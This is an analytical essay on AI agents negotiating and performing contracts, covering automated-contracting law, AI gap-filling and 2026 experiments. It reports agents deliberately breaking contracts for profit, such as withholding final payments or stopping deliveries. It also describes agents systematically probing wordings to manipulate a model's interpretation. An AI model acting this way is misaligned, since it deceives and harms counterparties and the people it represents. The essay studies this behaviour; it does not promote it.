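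According to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, the harder question is when a principal's earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to agreement. Recent rulings mostly hold the person or firm behind the software responsible. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after buying his ticket. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled that the person who directs an AI agent to enter a password-protected website is responsible for that access, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). Neither case concerned a contract negotiated by two agents.

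In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can enact. Under the model law, a contract remains valid even if no person reviewed it, its terms are in computer code, or its terms depend on changing data (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties agree otherwise, whoever uses a system is responsible for what it does, and an unexpected result does not in itself excuse them. The model law covers systems whose output can vary as well as deterministic ones like B2C2's.

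Countries can also adopt a separate provision on unexpected actions. Under it, a party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Firms can also write their own rules for such surprises. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer several in a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The parties can list which systems each may use, and can define an unexpected outcome by the limits in the contract, by what was reasonable to expect, or by the settings the user chose. Each rule requires a court to establish different facts:

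| Rule | When a party can escape the deal | What a court must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Quoine* | The other side's programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept, and set out to exploit this | The programmer's knowledge and purpose |
| Mance's dissent | A reasonable person would have seen a fundamental error | The circumstances of the trade |
| Model law's provision on surprises | The user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known this | What each side could expect |
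| Draft terms based on the user's settings | The system departed from the user's settings | The settings, usually from the user's own records |

The user's settings are the hardest of these for the other party to check. A user who regrets a deal could claim that its agent ignored a price limit, and the evidence would be on the computers of the user or the firm that supplies the agent. One version of the draft also lets the user decide, after an unexpected outcome, whether to be bound by it, as long as the user gives prompt notice. The user could then accept its agent's mistakes when they are favorable and reject the others. Another version requires the user to ask the other party to review the action, and the two can then agree to release the user.

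### Terms that a model fills in later

The parties can agree on a goal and let software work out the details when they are needed, instead of writing rules for every event. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett call such agreements self-driving contracts. For example, a supply contract could require a price that keeps the seller's margin at 10 percent, and a program could calculate that price each month from cost data. This works well when the parties can state the goal precisely and trust the data. If the goal is a "fair" price, the software also has to interpret what the contract means by "fair."

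Arbel and Hoffman (2024), in *Generative Interpretation*, used well-known court cases to show that language models could find the ordinary meaning of terms, measure ambiguity and fill gaps. They argue that models let courts cheaply and accurately estimate what the parties intended. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that small changes to the model, its settings or the question can alter the answer, often by enough to change who wins the case. They add that even a perfectly consistent model might measure the wrong thing. A model can write a persuasive opinion without having done the legal reasoning that makes a judgment legitimate.

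Arbel and Hoffman answered part of this criticism with a new test, which Hoffman describes in *Contract MadLibs*. They took real contracts, including a touring rapper's deal with a talent agency, and hid one negotiated term in each. Then they described a dispute that depended on the hidden term and asked people and models to choose the original term from four options. About 465 members of the public chose correctly about half the time, and language models did so 88 percent of the time. Practicing lawyers usually did better than the public, but not on a contract between a bottle maker and a tea company, where they scored 37.5 percent and the public scored 61.6 percent. Many of the lawyers chose the term they considered standard in the industry.

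The models also relied heavily on standard terms. They chose the right term 68 percent of the time even without seeing the contract. In a larger set of 119 commercial contracts, they scored at least 95 percent on promissory notes and credit agreements, which tend to follow templates, but only 61 percent on indemnification clauses, which parties negotiate individually. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed the usual market term, so asking several models would not have exposed the error. Contracts that protect a relationship-specific investment may often depart from standard terms in the same way, which would make AI gap-filling least reliable where hold-up matters most.

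The test also has limits, which Hoffman acknowledges. The parties had written the hidden terms, so other clauses may contain clues to them. There would be no such clues for an event nobody discussed. Choosing from four options is also easier than writing a term.

When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the visible part of each contract to favor the other side, the models chose the original hidden term only 60 percent of the time. Hoffman takes this as evidence that the models read the contract. It also means a drafter can influence how a model fills a gap by changing the clauses around it. An AI agent could do this systematically by testing hundreds of harmless-looking wordings. If each wording has an independent 1 percent chance of changing the model's answer, an agent that tests 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

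The other side could run the same model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. Hoffman expects such checks to eliminate most accidental gaps between sophisticated parties, so that the remaining ones would be deliberate. Some would remain because both sides accepted the model's answer, and others because one side disliked it but did not want to reopen the negotiations. A court would then need evidence of what each side had asked the model and learned, which again raises the problem of who keeps the records.

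### Whoever chooses the model

If an AI model fills the gaps in a contract, whoever chooses the model holds much of what Grossman and Hart call residual rights of control.

Suppose that records can prove the supplier has adapted the unit, but the parties don't yet know which adaptation the buyer will need. Their contract therefore leaves the price of an adapted unit to a language model. As before, the supplier adapts the unit only for a price of at least 13. Suppose the available models would set prices between 11 and 17. If the buyer can choose the model after the supplier has done the work, it will choose one that sets 11. The supplier would earn only 3, so it does not adapt the unit. If the supplier can choose, the price is 17, and the buyer gains 5, no more than from a plain unit. If they agree at the start on a model that would set 15, each gains 7.

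Hoffman proposes a less drastic use of models. Each side in a lawsuit would present its own results and disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, and a human judge would weigh the results along with other evidence. The judge would still make the final decision, but a party could try many models and present only the most favorable result.

A model that both parties chose at the start can change during a long contract. If the contract refers to whichever version is current when a dispute arises, the company that updates the model can change the answer without asking either party. If it refers to a fixed version, the company may have withdrawn that version by then. The parties can reduce both risks by choosing a model whose weights are public and storing a copy with the contract, along with the exact question and settings to use.

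## How AI agents write and keep contracts in experiments

Courts and programs matter most when a party would otherwise break its contract. Two experiments from 2026 had language models negotiate agreements and then carry them out. The experiments measured what the agents left out of the agreements and how often agents kept their word when they stood to gain by breaking it.

### A catering contract

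*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* introduced ContractSim, the more detailed of the two tests. One agent plays a customer and the other a caterer. They can talk for up to 50 rounds, and any contract they sign runs for 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even-numbered weeks. Both agents see every payment and delivery, but only the caterer sees ingredient prices, stock and spoilage.

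The researchers built six environments by combining three levels of uncertainty with two levels of stakes. The customer values a pizza at $12 when stakes are low and $20 when they are high, and the caterer starts with $20 or $40 respectively. Without uncertainty, ingredients arrive in full at fixed prices. At the highest level of uncertainty, mozzarella costs $1 or $3 with equal probability, an order of six units may bring only three, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil between deliveries. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both customer and caterer.

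The study treats a contract as a constraint on what the two parties do. A pair of strategies complies if it has at least a 95 percent probability of satisfying the terms. A contract can be incomplete in two ways. Its terms may allow several courses of action, as an order for "lunch every week" would. Or events may make the terms impossible to satisfy when the contract doesn't specify what to do next. For example, the basil for a promised pizza may have spoiled.

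The researchers calculated how rational players would behave and judged the agents against that. One type of player always tries to keep the contract, and another never pays or delivers anything. A third, the conditional complier, keeps the contract until the other side breaks it. The value of a contract is what each side can expect to earn from it if both are conditional compliers.

### What the agents agreed on

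The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In the four environments with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings of models produced contracts that on average benefited both sides. With high uncertainty, seven of the nine pairings did so when the stakes were high and three when the stakes were low. Across all environments, 15.1 percent of contracts left at least one side worse off in expectation than no deal would have.

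A simple haggling program that starts with an ambitious demand and gradually concedes found better contracts than the models did. The comparison favors the program, because the researchers ran it with many reserve positions and kept only its best reliable contracts, while each model pairing's result is an average of three negotiations. But the program knew only its own side's information, so lack of information doesn't explain why the models missed such deals.

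None of the agents' contracts included any of the optional clauses that the researchers looked for, seemingly because the agents did not think of them. The parties could have let the caterer replace a pizza with four soups, carry a shortfall over to the next delivery, or accept a deduction from the next payment. Such a clause would have taken almost no effort to draft, and the agents' instructions warned them that they could not renegotiate later. Theories that parties leave gaps deliberately don't fit well either, since these agents had no reputation to protect and did not know each other.

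When the researchers told the agents to be wary of default and to consider contingency clauses, the agents added some, but these barely changed the chance that the parties could keep the contract. Better clauses were available, since the best contracts with clauses gave both sides more than the best contracts without them and were just as reliable. The agents wrote clauses easily but had trouble fitting them to the quantities, the payments and the risk of spoilage.

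### Almost complete by one measure

The contracts scored 93.8 percent for completeness, which is surprising given the missing clauses. The score was high partly because the instructions required every contract to state the price of each dish, the quantity for each delivery and the amount of each payment. This removed most of the first kind of incompleteness before the negotiation began.

The rest of the explanation is how *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* defines the completeness score. It assumes that both sides try to comply, calculates the chance that the contract is still unbroken after each of the five deliveries, and averages the five results. Suppose there is a 2.1 percent chance at each delivery that bad luck makes the contract impossible to keep. The chance of completing all five deliveries is then 0.979⁵, or 89.9 percent, and the average of the five chances is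 93.9 percent. The study's averages are close to these, at 90.0 percent for the chance of keeping a contract and 93.8 percent for completeness.

The score therefore reflects how rarely and late trouble arises, not whether the parties have agreed on what to do about it. A contract certain to fail at the fifth delivery would still score 80 percent. A contract for very small quantities could score nearly 100 percent with no contingency clause, because the caterer would almost never run short. By the economists' definition, the agents' contracts had an obvious gap wherever the caterer might run short.

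### Keeping the contract

To study performance separately from negotiation, the researchers used a program to generate 180 catering contracts that varied in difficulty and in their clauses. They ran 4,860 games, each between a model and one of the calculated players, never between two models. No court enforced the contracts, and the only sanction available to either side was to stop paying or delivering.

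The table shows how often each model broke the contract first when it faced a conditional complier, and how much more it earned than a conditional complier would have in its place.

| Model | Broke the contract first, as customer | Extra earnings as customer | Broke the contract first, as caterer | Extra earnings as caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | $3.30 | 41.7% | $5.00 |
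| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | $12.10 | 16.1% | −$8.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | $22.30 | 28.9% | $5.70 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | – | 2.8% | – |

Customers typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. As long as the caterer kept its side of the contract, GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 83 percent of payment weeks. This closely fits the pattern, since a customer who makes five of six payments would have the same rate.

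Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' recorded reasoning and classified on average 93.6 percent of customers' breaches and 55.6 percent of caterers' breaches as deliberate. In most of the other cases, the caterer had planned badly and lacked ingredients or cash. Planning failures accounted for 65.5 percent of Gemini's breaches as a caterer. The classification is preliminary and leaves out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer, which had no usable reasoning. The models broke contracts about equally often whether a careful party had a 55 percent or a 95 percent chance of keeping them, so difficulty was not the main cause.

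Changing the payment schedule would not remove the temptation to break the contract, because late payment lets the customer withhold money and early payment lets the caterer stop delivering. In one of the test contracts, the customer pays $173 of the $180 total by week 7, when the caterer still has two deliveries to make. The caterer will receive only $7 for them, and the ingredients for each cost at least $24 at average prices, so a caterer without stock saves money by stopping. In one game, Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way and stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

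The models cheated others more easily than others could cheat them. When the other side broke the contract first, the models stopped performing in at least 89.5 percent of games. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 still lost an average of $19.60 before it stopped performing for customers who never paid.

### Telling an agent to be honest

The basic instructions were for each agent to maximize its own utility or profit, and they neither recommended nor prohibited breach. A principal who gives an agent such a goal may not realize that pursuing it includes withholding the last payment.

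Two additions to the instructions had a large effect. One told the agent not to break the contract first and to plan ahead so that it would not have to. The other told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke one. With such additions, the models broke between 2.8 and 13.1 percent of contracts.

Honesty reduced the principals' earnings. With both additions, customers' earnings fell toward those of a conditional complier, and caterers earned substantially less than a conditional complier. In a single deal without enforcement, a principal who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave the additions out. Also, no further contract followed the notice about future contracts, and agents that learned to recognize such empty warnings might ignore them.

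The researchers also presented the high-uncertainty catering game as a contract for hotel cleaning, with all amounts multiplied by 100, and for AI computing services, with amounts multiplied by 1,000. Averaged over both roles and all opponents, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32.0 percent of catering games, 43.8 percent of hotel games and 56.7 percent of computing games. The sums and the story changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Either way, a test with small stakes may understate how often an agent will break a larger contract.

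ContractSim does not let agents renegotiate or communicate after signing, so an honest caterer who runs out of basil cannot propose a remedy, and a dishonest one cannot demand a higher price for the next delivery. The study therefore measures breach but not hold-up through later bargaining, which needs a separate experiment.

### Contracts in code and in words

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforcement helps and whether the form of the contract matters. In their game, CT-Bench, two players start in one corner of a board of 16 colored squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the square's color. One player has red chips, the other has blue chips, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left,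 and one who doesn't earns nothing.

Players can promise to pay for each other's future steps. Such a promise creates a risk similar to hold-up, since a player who has already received help may refuse to return it. The researchers compared games that relied only on these promises with games in which the players could also negotiate one of three enforceable contracts before moving:

- A coded contract lists the squares on which one player pays for the other. Software transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
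- A natural-language contract consists of the negotiation itself. At each step, a separate language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- A profit-sharing contract gives one player up to 20 of the other's points if the other reaches the goal.

On boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other, both players finished in 61 percent of games without a contract. Coded contracts raised this to 79 percent, but natural-language contracts lowered it to 46 percent. Across all boards, profit-sharing made little difference. Both players succeeded in 62 percent of games with it and 60 percent without a contract.

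Bad judging probably doesn't explain why written agreements did worse than none. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among 1,155 moves that the judge had approved, though that check doesn't cover moves the judge wrongly refused. The coded and natural-language contracts covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game. Players needed four, so under both kinds of contract they had to make further deals for the rest. Players with coded contracts proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, while those with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When players with natural-language contracts declined a deal, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for players with coded contracts.

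The agents thus relied on an incomplete contract as if it were complete, and the partial agreement discouraged them from dealing with what it left out. This suggests a different danger from the one in Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's theory, where an extra clause starts new arguments.

Enforcement helped most against an unreliable partner. When Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B moved first, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In those games, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points without a contract and 48.5 with a coded one. When only one player needed help, coded contracts raised that player's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's score.

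These results come from six 2025 models that were instructed to be selfish. In most of the games, each model played against a copy of itself. The better models of late 2026 might detect that a contract covers only some of the squares they need. Conditions were also ideal for the coded contract, because the board was fully visible and software could check every move. Wyse and colleagues accept that such contracts may work less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

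### When future business protects a promise

Parties often keep unenforced promises because they want to go on trading. Such an informal agreement is called a relational contract. It holds if the one-time gain from breaking it is no greater than the value of the future dealings lost.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* derives the condition for two parties who deal with each other indefinitely and stop cooperating forever after a breach. Let *R* be what a party earns from each deal when both keep the agreement, *T* what it earns once by breaking it, and *P* what it earns from each deal after cooperation ends. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next deal relative to the present one, between 0 and 1. The party keeps the agreement if

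*T* − *R* ≤ δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ),

which is the same as δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The weight δ falls if the party is impatient or if the next deal may never happen. If the party doesn't discount the future and each deal has a 10 percent chance of being the last, δ is 0.9.

Suppose the supplier and the buyer in the hold-up example need a new unit every month. The buyer promises to pay 15 for each adapted unit, a promise no court would enforce. If both keep the agreement, each gains 7 per unit. Once the supplier has spent 8 on the adaptation, the buyer can refuse to pay 15 and bargain the price down to 11, which raises its gain to 11. From then on, the supplier delivers only plain units and each side gains 5. The buyer therefore keeps its promise if δ is at least (11 − 7)/(11 − 5), or two thirds.

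The condition is stricter if the buyer pays in advance, because the supplier can then take the 15 and deliver a plain unit. It is also stricter if a buyer who cheats can easily find another partner.

| Arrangement | Party tempted to cheat | *T* | *R* | *P* | Smallest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment after delivery | Buyer | 11 | 7 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Payment in advance | Supplier | 15 | 7 | 5 | 0.80 |
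| Payment after delivery, buyer can earn 6 elsewhere | Buyer | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Payment after delivery, buyer can earn 7 elsewhere | Buyer | 11 | 7 | 7 | None below 1 |

As the last two rows show, cheaper search can make hold-up worse. Once the buyer's agent can cheat a supplier and replace it with an equally good one, the supplier can't rely on the promise of 15.

AI agents could also strengthen relational contracts by making frequent small deals practical. Suppose a relationship has a 50 percent chance of ending each year for outside reasons. If the parties make one deal a year, δ is 0.5 and the buyer cheats, but if they make one a quarter at the same stakes, δ is about 0.84 and the buyer pays.

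A relational contract cannot protect a deal that both sides know is their last. Nothing followed the final payment in the catering contract, so δ was zero and the payment was very vulnerable.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated play with other ways to support cooperation in *CoopEval*. They had six language models play four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. In one-off games, the models consistently acted selfishly. Repeated play produced some cooperation, but it fell sharply when an agent's partners varied. The most effective methods were contracts that attached payments to each player's actions and mediators that made decisions for players who chose to delegate them. The contracts assume that someone can prove which action each player took, so they do not solve the supplier's problem.

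### What a reputation requires

A party that changes partners often can still have a reason to keep its promises if future partners learn about its past. Tewolde and colleagues explain that cooperation based on reputation requires players to see enough of each other's past behavior and to be likely to play again, though not necessarily with the same partner. A record of broken promises may not be enough, because an agent that stopped paying a dishonest supplier looks like a cheat to anyone who cannot also see what the supplier had done.

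Reputation needs more evidence to work than a relational contract does, because the two partners in a relational contract can each tell when the other has cheated. An outsider who hears that the buyer paid only 11 can't tell whether the buyer broke its promise or the supplier delivered a plain unit. If a court can't settle that dispute, other traders usually can't either, though they may notice a pattern if many suppliers complain about the same buyer.

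The record must also belong to someone who will lose business because of it. In ContractSim, a sentence or two of extra instructions greatly changed how often the same model broke its contracts. A record of how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved for one principal is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave for the next. A record of the principal's conduct is more useful, because the principal chooses the instructions and keeps the gain from a breach. Hadfield and Koh note that the systems for identifying and registering AI agents don't yet exist. They suggest that the law could either require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or firm that is responsible for it, or treat agents as legal persons with assets a court can seize.

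Registration works only if a new identity is expensive. In the example above, a buyer gains 4 by cheating once. If it could start again under a new name for less than 4, it could cheat one supplier after another. Suppliers could protect themselves by offering newcomers worse terms at first, but this would also hurt honest newcomers.

Records could be too harsh as well as too weak. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. In the catering games, even the conditional complier, when acting as a caterer, failed in 2.8 percent of contracts because of bad luck, and many of Gemini's breaches came from poor planning. Permanent exclusion would eventually remove many honest traders. Long records can also lead everyone to choose the same few agents with a good history, so new agents never get a chance to build one.

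Agents might also erase or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which traders can manipulate their histories. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if traders are long-lived, but it can sometimes survive if they stay in the market for a medium length of time. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of letting agents sell their reputations. A customer planning to leave the market would then have a reason to make even its last payment, because it could sell its clean record. But a cheat could buy that record and use it to win its next partner's trust.

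## Hold-up and renegotiation between two AI agents

The catering agents could break a contract but not renegotiate it. Hold-up requires a sunk investment and a chance to bargain again afterwards, and option contracts are a common defense against it.

Suppose the supplier and the buyer in the hold-up example sign a contract that lets the buyer purchase the unit for 15 after seeing whether the supplier has adapted it. The contract rules out any other sale. An adapted unit is worth 22 to the buyer, so the buyer purchases it and gains 7. The buyer would not pay 15 for a plain unit worth 10, and the supplier would then earn nothing. The supplier can predict this, so it adapts the unit and earns 15 − 8 = 7. A court only has to establish whether the buyer took the unit and paid for it.

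The option works only at certain prices. If the price were below 10, the buyer would take a plain unit too, and the supplier would have no reason to adapt it. If the price were below the supplier's cost of 8, adapting would lose money, and above 22 the buyer would never buy. Let *c* be the cost, *L* the value of a plain unit, *H* the value of an adapted one and *K* the option price. The condition is

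max(*c*, *L*) < *K* < *H*,

so any price between 10 and 22 works here.

Now suppose the buyer can drop the option and make a new offer after the supplier has spent 8. If the buyer makes a final offer of 1, the supplier accepts, because losing 7 is better than losing 8. If they split the value equally instead, the price is 11 and the buyer gains 11 rather than 7. The buyer drops the option in both cases, and a supplier who expects this does not adapt the unit.

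The ban on other sales also prevents the parties from trading a plain unit, which would be worth 10 to the buyer. Allowing that sale would do little harm, because with an equal split the supplier would earn 5 from a plain unit, less than the 7 it earns by adapting. The harm comes from letting the buyer discard the option on an adapted unit.

### Who benefits from the investment

Economists have found contracts that still work when the parties can renegotiate, but mostly for investments that benefit the investor directly. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) showed that simple option contracts lead to efficient investment if courts can verify delivery. Under these contracts, the seller decides whether to deliver, and the payment depends on that decision.

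Ordinary legal remedies can also be enough, as Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) showed in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*. In their model, a seller can invest to lower its own production costs. The parties sign a contract for a fixed quantity and can renegotiate freely. If they disagree, a court can order them to do what they promised.

Suppose a machine saves the seller $1 on every unit, and the contract is for 100 units. The efficient quantity turns out to be 60 or 140 with equal probability, and the parties split the gain from changing the order equally. If it is 60, the seller could still insist on delivering 100, and the machine would then save it $100. Cutting the order to 60 gives up $40 of these savings, which reduces the gain from renegotiation by $40. The seller bears half of that reduction, so its return on the machine is $80, although the machine saves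 only $60. If the efficient quantity is 140, the seller's return is $120, although the machine saves $140.

Edlin and Reichelstein call the excess a breach subsidy and the shortfall a holdup tax. In this example the two cancel out, so the seller's average return equals the machine's average saving of $100, and the seller buys the machine exactly when it is worth buying.

The contract works because the machine improves what the seller would get if talks failed. Adapting the unit doesn't improve what the supplier would get, since only the buyer gains from it. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call such investments cooperative. They conclude that if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, no contract does better than investing without one and bargaining afterwards.

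*Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* considers an intermediate case, in which an investment makes an asset more valuable both to its eventual owner and to the person who invests. An option works if the improvement in the investor's bargaining position outweighs the loss from hold-up. The supplier's investment doesn't improve its bargaining position, because the supplier has no use for the unit itself.

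### Five contracts and 1,440 games

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested how AI agents handle the supplier's problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sold to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol traded with a copy of itself. Each pairing played 96 scenarios under five sets of rules, for a total of 1,440 games. In one scenario, a seller could adapt a water treatment unit to fittings in the walls of an aquarium's tanks. Half the scenarios used the numbers above, in thousands of dollars, and half used triple those amounts. The researchers also wrote two versions of the prompts to check whether the wording affected the results.

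Each agent received a prompt with the name of the firm it represented, an instruction to maximize that firm's profit, a full explanation of the rules and values, and a statement that the parties would never meet again. Both agents decided whether to take part, and the seller then decided whether to adapt the unit. Each agent saw the other's moves but not its reasoning.

Four of the five sets of rules came from *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), which reports an experiment with 960 people. Yao and colleagues added the reference price as a control.

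| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | Human pairs in which the seller invested | Agent pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer makes one offer | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The buyer makes one offer; the rules mention 15 as a common, non-binding price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Binding option | The buyer can buy at 15; otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
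| Renegotiable option | The buyer can buy at 15, or drop the option and make one offer | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents behaved as backward reasoning predicts. Under the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign, since the seller would have had no reason to adapt the unit and the buyer would have paid 15 for something worth 10. Every game under the other rules ended in a sale. Except under the binding option, the buyer got a plain unit for almost nothing, with all but two of the offers at 0 or 1. One Opus seller reasoned that the buyer would do better to drop the option whether or not the seller adapted the unit, so adapting would cost 8 without raising revenue.

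No seller adapted the unit under the renegotiable option, so the games could not show how buyers would have treated one who did. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had adapted it and asked what they would do. No buyer used the option, and none offered more than 1, even when the unit was worth 66, so the sellers had been right not to trust them.

### Did the agents follow the payoffs?

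The researchers ran a further experiment without the instruction to maximize profit, since that instruction alone might have made agents behave ruthlessly. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding. Every seller still adapted under the binding option, and none did under the renegotiable option or without a contract. However, parts of the prompts still described the payoffs as profit, and the researchers did not ask agents to be fair in any version.

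The models might also have been applying the textbook result that options protect investment. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting was no longer profitable. In one case, adapting cost 8, a plain unit was worth 14 to the buyer, an adapted one was worth 42, and the option price was 10. The buyer would buy even a plain unit at that price, so adapting would only add to the seller's costs. All 48 sellers in games of this type signed the contract, and none adapted.

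In another case, a plain unit was worth 17, the option price was 21, adapting cost 30, and an adapted unit was worth 63. Adapting would have secured the sale, but the seller would have lost 9. Only nine games of this type reached the seller's decision, all with Opus sellers, and no seller adapted. GPT-6.1 Sol always declined such contracts as a seller, so the experiment does not show what it would have done after signing.

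In both cases, adapting would have increased the total gain, but the wrong option price prevented it. Before signing, firms that use options therefore need a fairly good estimate of the unit's value with and without adaptation.

In a final test, the roles were reversed so that the buyer invested, and the seller was a simple program that maximized its own revenue. In one scenario, the buyer was a film studio that could spend 0, 15, 30 or 45 on equipment, which made a contract worth 80, 145, 167.5 or 172.5 to it. When the program set the price, it took nearly all of the contract's value, so the studio did best to invest nothing. When the studio set the price, it did best to spend 30, which left it with 137 after paying the minimum price of 0.5. Opus and Sol chose the most profitable level in all 768 decisions, investing only when they could set the price.

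Smaller models played worse when they had the stronger position. When the agent could name the price, the best possible result averaged 137. GPT-5.6 Luna fell short of this by 88.9, mostly because it offered far more than it needed to for the program to accept. Telling it exactly which prices the program accepted reduced the shortfall to 37.2. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell short by 31.8 without this information and by 5.1 with it. A firm whose contract lets it set the price can still gain little if its agent sets the price badly.

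### Fairness as protection

People invested far more often than the agents when theory predicted that investment would be unprofitable. Part of the reason is that many buyers dislike paying almost nothing for work that cost the seller money. But a general concern for fairness does not explain why the renegotiable option raised investment by about 26 percentage points over no contract, because in both cases the buyer is free to set the price after the seller has invested.

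Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract changed what people felt they deserved, an idea Hart and Moore (2008) had proposed in *Contracts as Reference Points*. In their account, as in Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's model, people who feel shortchanged do a worse job in return. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) found such behavior in a laboratory study of the same name. Flexible contracts caused considerably more of it than rigid ones.

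An option at 15 could affect both sides in this way. The buyer may feel that it owes 15 for an adapted unit, or the supplier may be offended by an offer of 1 and refuse it. A refusal would cost the supplier 1 and the buyer 21. If the buyer thinks the chance of refusal is above two-thirds, it does better to pay 15 than to offer 1.

The agents showed neither reaction. Mentioning 15 as a reference price had no effect on them, though the human experiment had no comparable condition.

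The supplier can recover the cost of adapting a unit even if some buyers are unfair. Suppose fair buyers use the option after an adaptation, the rest offer nothing, and nobody pays for a plain unit. The supplier then needs at least a 53 percent chance of meeting a fair buyer, since 8 ÷ 15 = 0.53. If 80 percent of human buyers are fair, adapting pays. But if more than a third of buyers use agents that offer nothing, the chance falls below 53 percent, and suppliers who cannot tell which buyers use such agents would stop adapting units for human buyers too.

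This protection can survive when software negotiates. A principal could tell its buyer agent to honor option prices, or tell its seller agent to refuse insulting offers. In the catering experiment, a few added sentences greatly reduced how often agents broke contracts. But a buyer that honors the option earns 7 from a deal in which it could have earned 21, so a principal that cares only about profit would tell its agent to honor the option only if it expected some later benefit from being fair.

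### What the games do not settle

Yao and colleagues could reverse the prediction for every contract with an option except the renegotiable one. Under their rules, theory predicts no investment at any option price, so we cannot tell from the games whether sellers calculated this or recalled it from a textbook. The buyers' tiny offers suggest that sellers were right not to invest, whatever their reason.

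The comparison with people also has limits. The human subjects played for euros in a laboratory, while the agents received prompts about firms. The main results come from two models. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game between agents, so Claude Opus 5.5 never played against itself. The study did not pair agents with people, although many early deals will involve both.

The games also gave the buyer an unusually strong position, because each party knew exactly what the unit was worth and the buyer made a single final offer. Longer talks could leave the supplier with more, but it needs two thirds of the 12 that adaptation adds. In Erdogan and colleagues' price game, GPT-5.1 sellers in longer talks averaged more than that share only when they made the opening offer. Repeated dealings could also protect the supplier, as they can with any unenforced promise.

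The most important rule is that a buyer who dropped the option could never use it again. Suppose instead that the option stayed open. If the buyer offered 1 for the adapted unit and the supplier refused, the buyer's best remaining choice would be to pay 15 and gain 7, because otherwise it would get nothing. Knowing this, the supplier could safely refuse any offer below 15, so it would adapt the unit.

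Watson and Wignall (2010), in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, find that an option of this kind can protect even a cooperative investment if the buyer takes the final step that completes the trade. For example, a design firm creates a logo for a hospital, and the hospital decides whether to put it on its website. A court can see whether the logo is there without judging how good it is, so the contract can require payment when the hospital uses it.

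The result changes if the seller takes the final step. Suppose an advertising agency designs a poster and then decides whether to put it up on its own billboard. Posting costs the agency the same whether the design is good or bad, so the quality can't be inferred from its choice. The agency can get at most its usual bargaining share of the value it creates. With an equal split, that is too little for an investor in the supplier's position.

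Lyon's *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* (2004) reaches a similarly favorable conclusion about options the buyer controls. The disagreement with Hausch and Che's pessimistic result depends largely on the assumptions each model makes about a buyer who threatens to waste a good trade. Yao and colleagues' rules made that threat effective by destroying the option.

### When renegotiation costs almost nothing

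High negotiation costs can protect an investment by making it unprofitable to reopen the contract. Suppose the buyer must spend *r* before it can reopen the talks. With an equal split, dropping the option gives the buyer 11 − *r* instead of 7. If legal fees bring *r* to 5, the buyer keeps to the contract. If an AI agent reduces *r* to 0.05, the buyer drops the option and the supplier does not adapt. In *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, Vercammen also finds that contracts can be valuable for cooperative investments under conditions different from Hausch and Che's.

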